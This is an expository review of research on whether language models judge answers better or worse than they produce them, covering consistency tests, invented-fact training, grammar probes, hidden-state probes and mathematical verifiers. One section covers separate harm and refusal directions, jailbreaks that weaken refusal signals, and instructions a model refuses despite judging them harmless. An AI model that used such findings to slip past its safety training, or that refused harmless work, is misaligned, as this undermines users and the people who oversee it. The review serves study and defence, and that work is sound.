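| Right answer, incomplete explanation | −0.08 |
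| A valid example of the concept | 0.89 |
| An invalid example | 0.67 |
| An example and attributes that it has | 0.78 |
| An example and attributes, at least one of which it lacks | 0.91 |
| A list of valid examples | 0.60 |
| A list of properties the concept reliably has | 0.77 |

Models did well at recognising their own examples and badly at recognising incomplete explanations, where they agreed with themselves slightly less often than they would by chance. On the "none of the above" test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. About 30% of the time, GPT-5.2 chose the option it was supposed to have made correct.

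As with the six-yard line, a disagreement between a model's answer and its later judgment does not show which of the two is wrong. The multiple-choice tests are also closer to solving than to judging, because the model has to work out the answer to a new question.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.00 at recognising examples that lacked an attribute and −0.23 at recognising examples that had them all. A strict judge, which finds something missing nearly every time, would get both scores. Mistral Large showed the opposite pattern, recognising most of its valid examples but scoring −0.44 on its invalid ones, which it usually took to be valid. Each model's score on a single test rests on a few dozen instances, so smaller differences between models may be noise. When Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 instances five times each, though, an average of 92% of an instance's runs gave its most common outcome.

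In all ten yes-or-no tests, the consistent answer is "yes", whether the question is if an example is valid or if an explanation is flawed. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore score 1.00 on every row of the table. Li and colleagues had designed their tests to avoid this weakness. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to agree. Part of the variation between models may come from how readily each one says yes.

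### Consistent models and repeated mistakes

A developer who wants a model to check its own work might reasonably prefer one that agrees with itself. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether such models are also safer, using 215 medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. For each mistake, the dataset records whether a given model also makes it in the same situation.

In one case, a patient with heart disease reported chest tightness and wondered whether it was anxiety. A model replied that the symptoms were very consistent with anxiety and only then listed the signs that would call for urgent care. The clinicians judged that this delayed urgent safety instructions.

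Mancoridis and Hitzig paired models with medical concepts, such as asthma or triage, and compared consistency with the share of mistakes repeated across the 440 pairs. They adjusted for each model's accuracy on medical exam questions about the same concept. More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in consistency (0.21) goes with about 26% higher odds of repeating a mistake. They call this the *consistency dilemma*.

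The result is a reason not to treat agreement as proof of quality. If a model misjudges the urgency of a symptom and makes the same mistake when it reviews its advice, it will approve the advice. A less consistent model might correctly reject it.

The evidence for the dilemma is thin, however. The 440 pairs cover 49 concepts, so they come from only about nine models, and the pattern appears between models but not within them. When the analysis compares each model only with itself, the estimated effect falls from 1.12 to 0.15 on the regression's scale and is no longer distinguishable from zero. A model's consistency about asthma, for example, doesn't help predict whether it makes more mistakes on asthma than on other topics. The models may also differ in ways besides consistency that explain the pattern between them.

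The result also depends heavily on the incomplete-explanation test. Without it, the effect drops by 45% and loses statistical significance under the stricter of the two standard-error calculations. Mancoridis and Hitzig suggest that this test resembles the clinical mistakes, which often involve leaving out a warning. But a model scores well on the test by noticing that its explanation is incomplete, and one would expect that skill to prevent omissions. A tendency to say yes could explain the pattern more easily if models that agree readily in the tests also go along with a patient's own account of the symptoms, but nobody has tested this.

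### Recognising facts before recalling them

Davidson and colleagues tracked how well models answered and judged as they learned, whereas the experiments described so far looked for disagreements between answers and judgments in finished models. Studying models during training made it possible to control how often each model saw a fact. That frequency is nearly impossible to know for a commercial model.

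Researchers invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten sentences stating each one in different words. They trained eight open models on these sentences, with no questions in the training. The models were a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen families. After each pass through the sentences, they asked the models for the facts and had them judge right and wrong candidate answers. They put each judging question in two forms, "is this correct?" and "is this incorrect?", so that a model could not do well by habitually saying yes.

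Every model learned to verify the facts before it could state them. For a while, a model could judge answers well above chance but almost never produce the correct one. The gap usually closed with more training, although the smaller Phi model had a gap throughout. The training loss, the error measure that developers watch, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

Forgetting showed the opposite pattern. When Davidson and colleagues continued training the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences drawn from Wikipedia facts, the models' ability to state the invented facts fell sharply, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and then levelled off above chance. Larger models and those that had trained on the invented facts for longer kept more of their ability to verify them.

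So models can verify a fact before they can answer with it, and they can still verify it after they lose the ability to answer with it. The gap is therefore forward both when they learn the fact and when they forget it. This design is much stronger than comparing finished models, because the same facts appear in both roles and the researchers know exactly what each model saw. However, the facts are simple and the training sentences unusually clear, so the timing may differ in ordinary training.

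To see whether commercial models behave similarly, the researchers asked them about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which get different amounts of coverage. The models could neither state nor verify obscure facts. They could verify facts with somewhat more coverage but often could not state them, and they could do both for well-covered facts. The basketball scores from around 2013 belong to the middle group, since GPT 5.4 verified them far better than it recalled them.

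The overall figures look like a large forward gap. GPT 5.4 gave the right answer 45% of the time and had a balanced accuracy of 73% as a judge. With the usual correction for chance, though, the gap nearly vanishes:

| Model | Answers correct | Balanced accuracy as judge | Judge, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.39 | −0.22 |
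| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.34 |

Davidson and colleagues report that smaller models have wider gaps, but this holds only if the scores are left uncorrected. GPT 5.4 nano has the widest gap by their measure, 39 points, even though it could neither answer nor judge. The experiments with invented facts avoid this problem, because the models in them judged well above chance while getting almost no answers right. For the commercial models, the corrected averages suggest that a forward gap appears on partly known facts and mostly disappears, or slightly reverses, on the rest.

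The judges' errors were mostly false acceptances. At low reasoning effort, GPT 5.4 accepted 82% of right answers but rejected only 64% of wrong ones. At medium effort, it accepted 90% of right answers and rejected 61% of wrong ones, while its own answers got no better. Extra thinking evidently did not supply facts the model lacked. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not lean toward accepting answers at low effort.

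The GPT 5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro often declined to give old lottery numbers, but no model declined to judge whether a given set was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes resorted to guessing the question's purpose. In one case it accepted the numbers, reasoning that statements in prompts like this are often accurate. In another it rejected them, reasoning that they were probably made up to test for hallucination.

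Using another company's model as the judge helps less than one might hope, because the two models can make the same errors. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false share-index values 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and the same false basketball scores 2.3 times as often.

### When a fact changes

Davidson and colleagues found one exception to the forward gap. After a model had learned an invented fact, they replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one and continued training. The model soon gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But when asked to verify answers, it accepted the new one and still accepted the old one. They call this a "multi-verse" state.

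Suppose a model always gives the current answer to a question but, when asked to judge answers, accepts both the current one and an outdated one. It scores 100% as an answerer. As a judge of current and outdated answers, its balanced accuracy is 50%, or zero after correcting for chance. False acceptances cause this reverse gap. If the wrong answers were random instead of outdated, the same judge might score highly.

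The cause is fairly clear. The new sentences give the new answer but don't mention that the old one is now false. Ordinary writing often leaves this out too, as news of a new chief executive seldom repeats that the previous one no longer holds the job. The model has to pick one answer to an open question, so the newer answer displaces the older, but it doesn't have to choose between them when it judges each one separately.

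Davidson and colleagues used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking of popular songs in the United States, to look for traces of this in commercial models. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash whether a particular song held a particular position in a given week. Some false claims used the song that held that position a few weeks earlier or later, and others used a random song from the top ten.

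Both models were worse at rejecting songs from neighbouring weeks than random songs. The odds of a correct rejection were about 42% lower for GPT 5.4 and 37% lower for Gemini 3 Flash. The effect was strongest for songs one week away and faded by five weeks.

This fits the multi-verse idea, but a vague memory of dates would produce much the same result. Gemini 3 Flash was confused about equally by earlier and later songs, which suggests vague dates, since a song that reached the position the following week was not an outdated answer in the week of the question. GPT 5.4 had more trouble with earlier songs, as expected if old facts linger. The analysis also covers only rejections, so it shows a weakness in judging but doesn't show that either model could have named the right song.

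### What would reconcile the results

Davidson and colleagues argue that their findings do not conflict with those of West and colleagues, who studied a different class of task. This argument applies to the dialogues and summaries but not to the trivia experiment, where the task is factual and GPT-4 still misjudged a fifth of the answers to questions it had solved.

How well a model knows the facts could explain part of the difference. GPT-4 answered 88% of the trivia questions correctly, so it could probably recall most of the answers easily, not just recognise them. That leaves little room for a forward gap, and any mistake in judging adds to a reverse one. Davidson and colleagues give a similar explanation for why an earlier study by Song and colleagues found no gap for Qwen-2 models on another set of factual questions. On this view, a forward gap should appear on facts a model has half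 learned, and a reverse gap, if any, on facts it knows well.

But coverage explains only why the forward gap closes, not why a judge that knows the answer gets the verdict wrong. The instructions may matter here. Davidson and colleagues told the open models to reason before giving a verdict. Oh and colleagues told theirs to "simply answer" with a label, and most of Mancoridis and Hitzig's prompts allowed only "yes" or "no", so the models couldn't work through the question again before judging. Extra reasoning had only a small effect on GPT 5.4, which is evidence against this explanation when the model doesn't know the relevant fact, but is only weak evidence when it does.

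The studies also differ in the candidate answers they ask the model to judge. A short, clear statement of fact is easier to judge than Vicuna's rambling replies or a subtly wrong summary, and an outdated answer is harder to reject than a random one. The mix of candidates in each study therefore partly determines the size of the gap it finds, and even the direction.

One experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would sort questions by how reliably a model answers them, then pair each question with its right answer and with wrong answers that are random, plausible, outdated or the model's own past mistakes. The model would judge every answer both with and without a chance to reason first, and researchers would need to correct both scores for chance. If the reverse gap on well-known facts vanished when the model could reason, the gap would come mostly from how researchers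 ask for verdicts. If it remained, the model would be failing to use knowledge that its own answers show it has. A 2026 study, covered in the next section, takes memory out of the comparison by having models answer and judge from a given passage.

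## Evidence from model internals and from different ways of asking

A model that gives a bad verdict may lack the knowledge it needs or fail to use knowledge it has. A developer may be able to access unused knowledge by rewording the question or reading the model's internal state, but neither will help if the knowledge is missing.

### Judging with the passage in view

Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, put all the necessary facts in the prompt, so missing facts could not explain a gap between answering and judging. Two models answered questions about a passage and then judged their own answers with the passage still in the prompt. They answered more accurately than they judged on three reading-comprehension benchmarks (SQuAD 2.0, DROP and HotpotQA), but not on a fourth, MuSiQue, where each question requires combining several facts.

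The models judged their own answers, so if both scores are plain accuracy, the judges did worse on those three benchmarks than they would have by approving every answer. Compared with approving everything, a judge gains a point for each wrong answer it rejects and loses one for each right answer it rejects, so these judges must have rejected more right answers than wrong ones.

MuSiQue may be an exception because its questions are harder, not because the models judged them better. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the model answers 90% of questions correctly, there is a reverse gap of 12 points, but if it answers 50% correctly, there is a forward gap of 20 points. The gap changes direction at 75%, even though the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stays the same.

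Bandyopadhyay looked for the cause in the models' attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences what a model computes next. When judging, the models attended to the passage three to five times less than when answering, and they barely attended to the candidate answer. This is consistent with the models giving verdicts without checking the text. But the difference between the tasks may also explain the result, because answering often requires copying words from the passage, which draws attention to it, while the verdict "correct" doesn't appear there. To show that low attention causes the errors, researchers would have to raise it and find that the verdicts improve.

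Bandyopadhyay also fine-tuned the models, training them further on a narrow task. Training on answering made them accept too many answers when judging, and training on judging made their answers worse. Bandyopadhyay concludes that the asymmetry is not an artifact of training. The results suggest that practice in one role doesn't carry over to the other. But they also show that training on answers can change how a model judges, so the models' original training might have affected their judging too.

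Accepting too many answers can also hide the problem. As a judge comes closer to approving everything, its accuracy approaches the model's accuracy as an answerer, so the reverse gap in raw accuracy shrinks while the judge becomes less useful.

If judges don't use what they know, giving them their own answer to the question should help. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues compared 11 models on 21 tasks and found that how well a model answered was only weakly related to how well it judged, mainly because its verdicts were sensitive to the particular response it was judging. The two abilities became more closely linked when the judge had its own answer as a reference.

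This is good evidence that unaided judges often do not solve the problem again and compare answers. However, a closer link does not always mean better judging, since a model whose reference answer is wrong will tend to reject right answers. The method also does little for a model that judges its own work, because its reference will usually match the answer it is judging.

### Knowing grammar and answering questions about it

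Linguists have had a similar dispute about grammar. Language models rarely write ungrammatical English, yet some do badly when asked whether a sentence is grammatical. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) reported that three models performed almost at chance on some of these tasks. The models also gave unstable answers and tended to say "yes". Dentella and colleagues took this as a sign that the models' knowledge of language differs from people's.

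There is another way to test what a model knows about grammar. A language model works by assigning a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole sentence:

P(sentence) = P(word 1) × P(word 2, given word 1) × P(word 3, given words 1 and 2) × …

Researchers can compare the probabilities a model gives to a *minimal pair*, which is two sentences that differ in one feature, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". If the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, it has learned the rule in at least one sense, because it is more likely to write that version.

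Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompting with direct probability measurements on three of Google's Flan-T5 models and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. They used 735 minimal pairs from two collections of grammar tests. In the prompts, they either showed the model a single sentence and asked whether it was "a good sentence of English", or showed it both sentences and asked which was better. Comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences nearly always gave the best results.

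Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Comparing probabilities only requires ranking two sentences, whereas a yes-or-no answer also requires a cutoff for what counts as grammatical. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 95% for grammatical sentences and 80% for ungrammatical ones. It will answer "yes" to all of them and get a balanced accuracy of 50%, even though it ranks every pair correctly.

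Asking which of two sentences is better removes that difference, since both methods then involve choosing between two options. Every model that had scored above chance on single sentences improved when given both, but comparing the sentences' probabilities still tended to do better. So a badly placed threshold explains only some of the failures.

In their simplest experiment, Hu and Levy gave the models unfinished sentences such as "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" and measured the probability of the word that came next. They then asked the models which word was most likely to come next. The probabilities often differed between the two methods, whereas a model that could report its own predictions would give the same probabilities both times. Across the experiments, the match between the two methods generally got worse as the questions became less like ordinary word prediction.

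Hu and Levy see this as a possible case of the distinction between *competence* (what someone knows) and *performance* (what they manage to do with it in a particular situation). A test measures the intended ability along with its *task demands*, which are everything else needed to complete it. To answer a yes-or-no question about grammar, a model has to understand that the question is about the sentence's form, apply what it knows to a quoted sentence, and turn the result into a "yes" or "no". A model that knows the grammar can still fail at any of these steps.

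The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this distinction for language models. People who make mistakes may correct themselves with more time to think, but Katzir argues that for a language model "further time and resources are of no use". Hu and Levy reply that examples in the prompt, or a chance to reason before answering, can correct a model's mistakes. Their view has the better support here, although they tested neither remedy themselves.

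Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) made a similar case in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, a reply to Dentella and colleagues. They compared the probabilities that models assigned to the same sentences, arranged in minimal pairs. According to the review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the models had perfect or near-perfect scores on most of the constructions. The exception was centre embedding, which puts clauses inside one another, as in "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught died", and on which people also score near chance. The differences in probability also strongly predicted people's judgments.

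The reply shows that the models had learned more grammar than their answers suggested, but not that they could judge a sentence on its own, which is what Dentella and colleagues asked them to do. Probability alone is a poor guide to whether a single sentence is grammatical, since a long grammatical sentence with rare words can be much less probable than a short ungrammatical one.

Task demands can also be used to explain away any failure, unless separate evidence shows that the model has the relevant knowledge. Sentence probabilities provide that evidence for grammar, and GPT-4's own answer provided it when it named Coventry as Nigel Hawthorne's birthplace. Even with such evidence, the model's verdict can still be wrong, as when a code reviewer rejects a correct program despite having the knowledge to recognise it as correct.

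The grammar results are close to a reverse gap, but Hu and Levy did not have the models write sentences and then judge them. The models they tested are also old, and they left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities for its chat models. The results don't extend to all of language either. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß studied pragmatics, which concerns whether a remark suits its context. They found that many models were substantially better at judging remarks than at producing appropriate ones.

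### Reading a grade from hidden states

With an open model, researchers can also look for a judgment that the model does not express. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. Without changing the model, researchers can train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict a label, such as whether an answer is good, from those numbers.

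*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the grades that small models write for an answer with the grades that probes predict from the models' hidden states. Llama-3-8B answered questions from three maths and science benchmarks. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities: consistency with the question, logic, informativeness, fluency and factual accuracy. Four smaller models then graded the answers using the same instructions.

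The table gives F1 scores for sorting answers into high quality (a score of 4 or 5) and low quality, averaged over the five qualities and three benchmarks. Each F1 score is an average of the scores for the two classes, weighted by class size. Always answering "low quality" would score 45.

| Small model | When asked for a grade | With a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52 | 78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 46 | 78 |
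| Qwen3-1.7B | 52 | 81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58 | 78 |

When asked, the smaller models did barely better than giving the same answer every time. Their hidden states evidently contained information about the grades, but the models did not use it in their written replies.

The comparison favours the probes, though, because Li, Zhang and colleagues trained them on DeepSeek's grades, while the models had to infer the standard from the prompt. A probe can learn what separates a 3 from a 4 in DeepSeek's grading. But training on the grades didn't guarantee success. Qwen3-0.6B averaged only about 50 after fine-tuning on them, and RoBERTa, an older language model trained on the same grades, did about as well as always answering "low quality". The small number of training examples may have hurt these larger models more than the probes.

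The test sets were also small. Li, Zhang and colleagues kept equal numbers of answers at each score, which left between 17 and 142 test items for each combination of quality and benchmark. On the smallest test, one answer changes accuracy by about six percentage points. The averages in the table are therefore more reliable than any single result included in them.

When Li, Zhang and colleagues trained the probes for Qwen3-1.7B on one maths benchmark and tested them on the other, the average fell from about 80 to 46, almost the same score as always answering "low quality" would get. Their numbers don't support their description of the two-way probe as fairly robust to this change. A general sense of whether an answer is good should carry over from one set of maths problems to another.

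The probes may have learned something narrower, such as the style of answers that DeepSeek grades highly. DeepSeek's grades can also be wrong. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found that simple features of wording, such as sequences of parts of speech, could predict 70% of model judges' decisions on maths answers. A probe that reproduces such a judge's grades may therefore be detecting wording rather than correct reasoning.

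Li, Zhang and colleagues used the probes to select training examples for another model. That model did about as well as it did with examples selected by DeepSeek, and better than with randomly selected ones. The probes could have achieved this by roughly filtering for familiar material, without detecting what makes an answer good.

Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that evaluating takes much less capacity than generating. Their main experiment doesn't test this, because the small models never had to answer the questions they graded. It shows a difference between two ways of getting a grade from a model, not a forward gap.

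A successful probe shows that something in the hidden states correlates with the label, but not what that something is or whether the model uses it. Testing the probe on new kinds of material helps show what it detects. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Recognising harm and refusing

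*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) did this for safety. Earlier work had found a *refusal direction*, a pattern in the hidden states that makes a model refuse when researchers add it. Many people assumed this pattern represented the model's recognition of harm.

Zhao and colleagues compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the end of the formatting markers that follow it, which mark the start of a chat model's turn to reply. At the end of the instruction, the states grouped mainly by whether the instruction was harmful, while at the end of the markers they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. When the model accepted a harmful instruction, its hidden states resembled those for harmless instructions at the later point, but still resembled those for harmful ones at the earlier point.

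They then calculated a *harmfulness direction*, the average difference between hidden states for harmful and harmless instructions. Adding either this or the refusal direction to the hidden states for a harmless instruction could make a model refuse it. To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". The model normally replied "No" for a harmless instruction. Adding the harmfulness direction changed its reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally did not.

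Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged. A reader of their post on the forum LessWrong pointed out that their test counts "No" as a refusal. If the direction simply makes negative words more likely, the model will keep saying "No" however harmful it judges the instruction to be. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that the direction may work in this shallow way. Asking whether the instruction is safe would be a better test, because a model whose judgment was unchanged would then have to answer "yes". The switch to "Certainly" is harder to explain this way, since a direction that only triggered refusals would not be expected to cause it.

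Later work supports the separation but complicates it. *HARC* (2026) found in five families of models that the two directions diverge in certain layers, mostly late ones in Llama-3.1-8B. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) showed that changing one direction can affect another even when the two are at right angles. It also found several independent mechanisms behind refusal, so no single direction represents all of it.

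The harmfulness direction may also reflect something trivial, such as whether an instruction ends in a word or a punctuation mark. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar direction, also measured at the last token of the instruction. In 71 of 75 training runs, which token came last explained how strongly an instruction matched the direction. In that study, 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, so a probe could separate many of them without detecting harm. Zhao and colleagues' instructions may not have this flaw, and punctuation seems unlikely to explain why a model would say "Certainly" when asked about harm. But any probe at that position needs to be tested for whether it is only detecting the last token.

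If the separation holds, it could explain some over-refusal. Zhao and colleagues found instructions that a model refused even though its hidden states for them were similar to those for harmless instructions. They also found that some *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, weakened the refusal signal much more than the harm signal.

In both cases the model's internal judgment is better than its behaviour, which is the opposite of a reverse gap. The findings are still relevant because they suggest that a model can refuse correctly without the signal it would need to judge harm correctly. Behavioural tests are needed to find out whether its stated verdicts match its refusals.

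Zhao and colleagues also turned the harm signal into a filter, called Latent Guard, which classifies an instruction by the group its hidden state falls into. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, Latent Guard built on a Qwen2 model was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a moderation classifier from Meta. Jiao, Liu and colleagues, in *LLM Safety From Within*, built a detector from a model's internal layers and report that it beats guard models that rely only on the last layer. A good filter of this kind shows that the model contains useful information, but not that the model would give the same verdict if asked.

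### When a label lowers the score

A judge may also have the information it needs for a fair score but base its score on something irrelevant instead. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) took 4,500 questions with answers and changed how the answers were presented, but not their content. For example, they put "GPT-2:" in front of an answer or added that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful. Seven models then scored the answers from 1 to 10.

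Unfavourable changes lowered the average score given by every judge, by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable changes had little effect, and some lowered scores. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the note about unhappy reviewers lowered an answer's score by about 1.6 points, and even a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful lowered it by nearly half a point. The overall pattern remained when the judges could reason before scoring. If a system accepted only answers above a certain score, such judges would cause it to wrongly reject more answers.

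Some of this may be reasonable. If most reviewers really found an answer unhelpful, a careful human judge might also look at it more critically. Lowering a score because of a "GPT-2:" label is harder to defend, since the judge can read the whole answer.

Xu and colleagues then examined the hidden states of three open judges and found a direction associated with each kind of bias. They ran steering experiments on three kinds of unfavourable cue. Adding the direction to the hidden states for an unaltered answer lowered its score, as the cue would have. Subtracting it when the cue was present brought the score back close to the original. Random changes of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. Directions for other kinds of bias had less than half the effect, which suggests that the method does more than raise or lower scores generally.

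The score recovers without any new information about the answer, so the judge must still have had what it needed to give its original score. This is some of the best evidence that a judge can have usable knowledge even when its verdict is bad. But the original score is only the judge's own opinion of the plain answer, and it may have been wrong too. Xu and colleagues also claim only that changing this direction is enough to control the bias, not that the bias normally arises through it.

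The same directions can help predict bad scores. Xu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states to predict whether a cue would lower the score it gave by at least one point. On three benchmarks not used for training, their method could tell a case where the score fell from one where it didn't 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that saw only the text and 50% for guessing. A developer could use such predictions to send doubtful verdicts to a person, but only with access to the judge's hidden states, which companies that sell closed models generally do not provide.

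## Verifiers in mathematics

In most of the experiments so far, a person or another model had to decide whether a verdict was right, and could also be wrong. Mathematics removes much of that doubt because a program can compare a numerical answer with an answer key, test a finished sudoku against the rules, or check a proof written in a formal language. Researchers can therefore score a model as both solver and judge without relying on any model's judgement.

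These checks can reject correct answers. For example, a program that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, collected error rates from 58 studies of the verifiers that developers use in training. In one audit they cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and had most often been rejected because their language, formatting or notation differed from the key. Such mistakes can distort the measurement of a model judge. If a check rejects a correct answer and the judge accepts it, the study will record the judge's correct decision as a false acceptance.

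An answer key also can't show whether the reasoning was sound, since a solution can reach the right number through a mistake. Proofs have no answer key, so human experts usually grade them, which costs much more.

### Self-critique in 2023 and 2024

Early studies tested whether models could improve their answers by criticising them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) and *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) found that self-critique often lowered accuracy, partly because models rejected correct answers.

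The judge from the first section shows how this happens. It rejects 24 of the model's 100 answers, and 18 of those were right. If the model retries all 24, it has to get 18 right just to match its original score. Wrong rejections do the most damage when the model was usually right, because it then has many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to fix.

Other work from the period found errors in the opposite direction. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, judges saw two answers to a maths problem and had to say whether both, one or neither was correct. The four strongest judges were right more than 95% of the time when both answers were correct, and did worst when both were wrong. When exactly one was correct, judges tended to prefer the answer from the model that was better at maths overall. When the weaker model had the right answer, the judges' accuracy was often below 20%.

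The errors may differ because the models were asked to do different things. A model asked to criticise an answer will look for faults, whereas a model asked to compare two polished answers may go by how convincing they look. The comparison study also got better results by having the judge solve the problem itself and taking the majority of the three answers.

### Checking one's own answers and other models'

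Lu and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind, with 37 open models on nine benchmarks. The benchmarks covered school maths, competition problems, sudoku, matrix multiplication and factual questions. Models judged their own answers and those of other models, both from the same family and from different ones. They could reason before giving a verdict.

Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges overall, but they did not gain more from checking their own work. Verifier gain, the improvement from keeping only the answers a verifier accepts, was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from another model family. The main cause was that better solvers accepted more of their own wrong answers, as described in the first section, although they accepted slightly fewer wrong answers from other families.

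Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models already check their work while solving problems. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from the DeepSeek family, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A separate round of checking helped Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 somewhat, but Qwen3 and DeepSeek hardly at all. If so, a strong model corrects the mistakes it can recognise before it answers, and a second check by the same model seldom catches the rest.

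The explanation is plausible, but a keyword search is weak evidence for it. A model can write "wait" without checking anything, and the comparison covers four model families that also differ in age and training. Shared misunderstandings could have the same effect, since a model that misreads a problem once may misread it again as judge. Lu and colleagues found some support for this among models from different families. Judges accepted more of a solver's wrong answers when their own solutions more closely resembled the solver's. Checking during solving can't easily explain that pattern, because the judge had not seen the solver's solutions before.

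Some of the difference in gain is also arithmetic. The judge from the first section gives a gain of only 4.7 points because the solver is already right 90% of the time. With a solver that is right half the time, the same judge would give a gain of 16.7 points. A strong model therefore has less room for gain when it judges itself than when it judges solvers from other families, which are mostly weaker. This arithmetic affects verifier gain but not the false-acceptance rates, which count only wrong answers.

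Training had a similarly mixed effect. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after reinforcement learning that improved their reasoning. The trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from judging themselves, but they gained more from judging answers from other model families. Training on answers alone might create a reverse gap, as discussed earlier, because it gives a model practice at solving but not at judging. These results fit that idea only for self-checking.

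The study does not show a clear reverse gap, since approving nearly everything keeps a judge's raw accuracy close to the solver's.

Judging was easiest relative to solving on sudoku, a logic puzzle called 3SAT and the two sets of maths problems. Sudoku and 3SAT solutions can be checked quickly without any further information, so the result agrees with the argument from complexity theory. The version of matrix multiplication used in the tests had no such shortcut, and judging answers to science or general knowledge questions required much the same knowledge as answering them. One of the maths sets, the AIME competition, was an outlier in some analyses, possibly because some models had been trained on similar problems.

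### Proofs judged step by step

The best evidence for a forward gap in mathematics comes from *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025). They took 80 problems from recent olympiads, competitions for very strong school and university students, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions in numbered steps. Experts spent more than 500 hours grading 200 solutions, containing 1,860 steps in total. A step counted as correct only if it was true and properly justified, and any step that depended on an earlier mistake counted as wrong.

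Each of the three models then judged its own solutions. For every solution, Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps the model got right (the *solve rate*) with the share on which its verdict matched the experts' (the *verification rate*). For all three models, the verification rate was higher on all but a few problems. Both rates cover the same steps, and the models had far more room to reason than in most of the studies described earlier.

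Approving every step can't explain the advantage. Although 58% of the steps in the dataset were correct, approving them all would only equal the solve rate, as it does with whole answers, and the models did better than that.

A poor judge can still do better than one that approves everything. Llama-3.3-70B, which judged the same solutions without having written any of them, accepted 98.4% of the right steps but caught only 10.1% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts were 61% correct, slightly above the 58% for approving everything. A higher verification rate therefore shows the direction of the gap but is only weak evidence of whether the judge is reliable.

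The grading rule also makes the two rates hard to interpret on their own. If a solution goes wrong at step 4 of 12, the solver loses nine steps for one mistake, and a judge that spots the mistake can get nine verdicts right. Results for whole solutions are easier to interpret, because each solution is either sound throughout or flawed. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions (6%) were sound throughout. As a judge of all 200 solutions, it accepted 98% of the sound ones and rejected 59% of the flawed ones. Its Youden's J, the difference between its acceptance rates for sound and flawed solutions, was 0.56.

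So Claude was much better at recognising a flawed proof than at writing a sound one, even after correcting for chance. This comparison is less direct than the step-level one because most of the 200 solutions came from other models. Claude's own mistakes were also the easiest to catch. But these differences seem unlikely to explain the gap between 6% and 56%.

GPT-5 was the best judge, accepting 86% of the sound proofs and rejecting 94% of the flawed ones. Weaker models failed mostly by approving too much. From the strongest judges to the weakest, the share of right steps accepted rose towards 100%, while the share of wrong steps caught fell towards zero. The ranking roughly followed the models' ability to solve such problems. Pandit and colleagues take this to suggest that a judge needs some minimum skill at solving before it can find mistakes.

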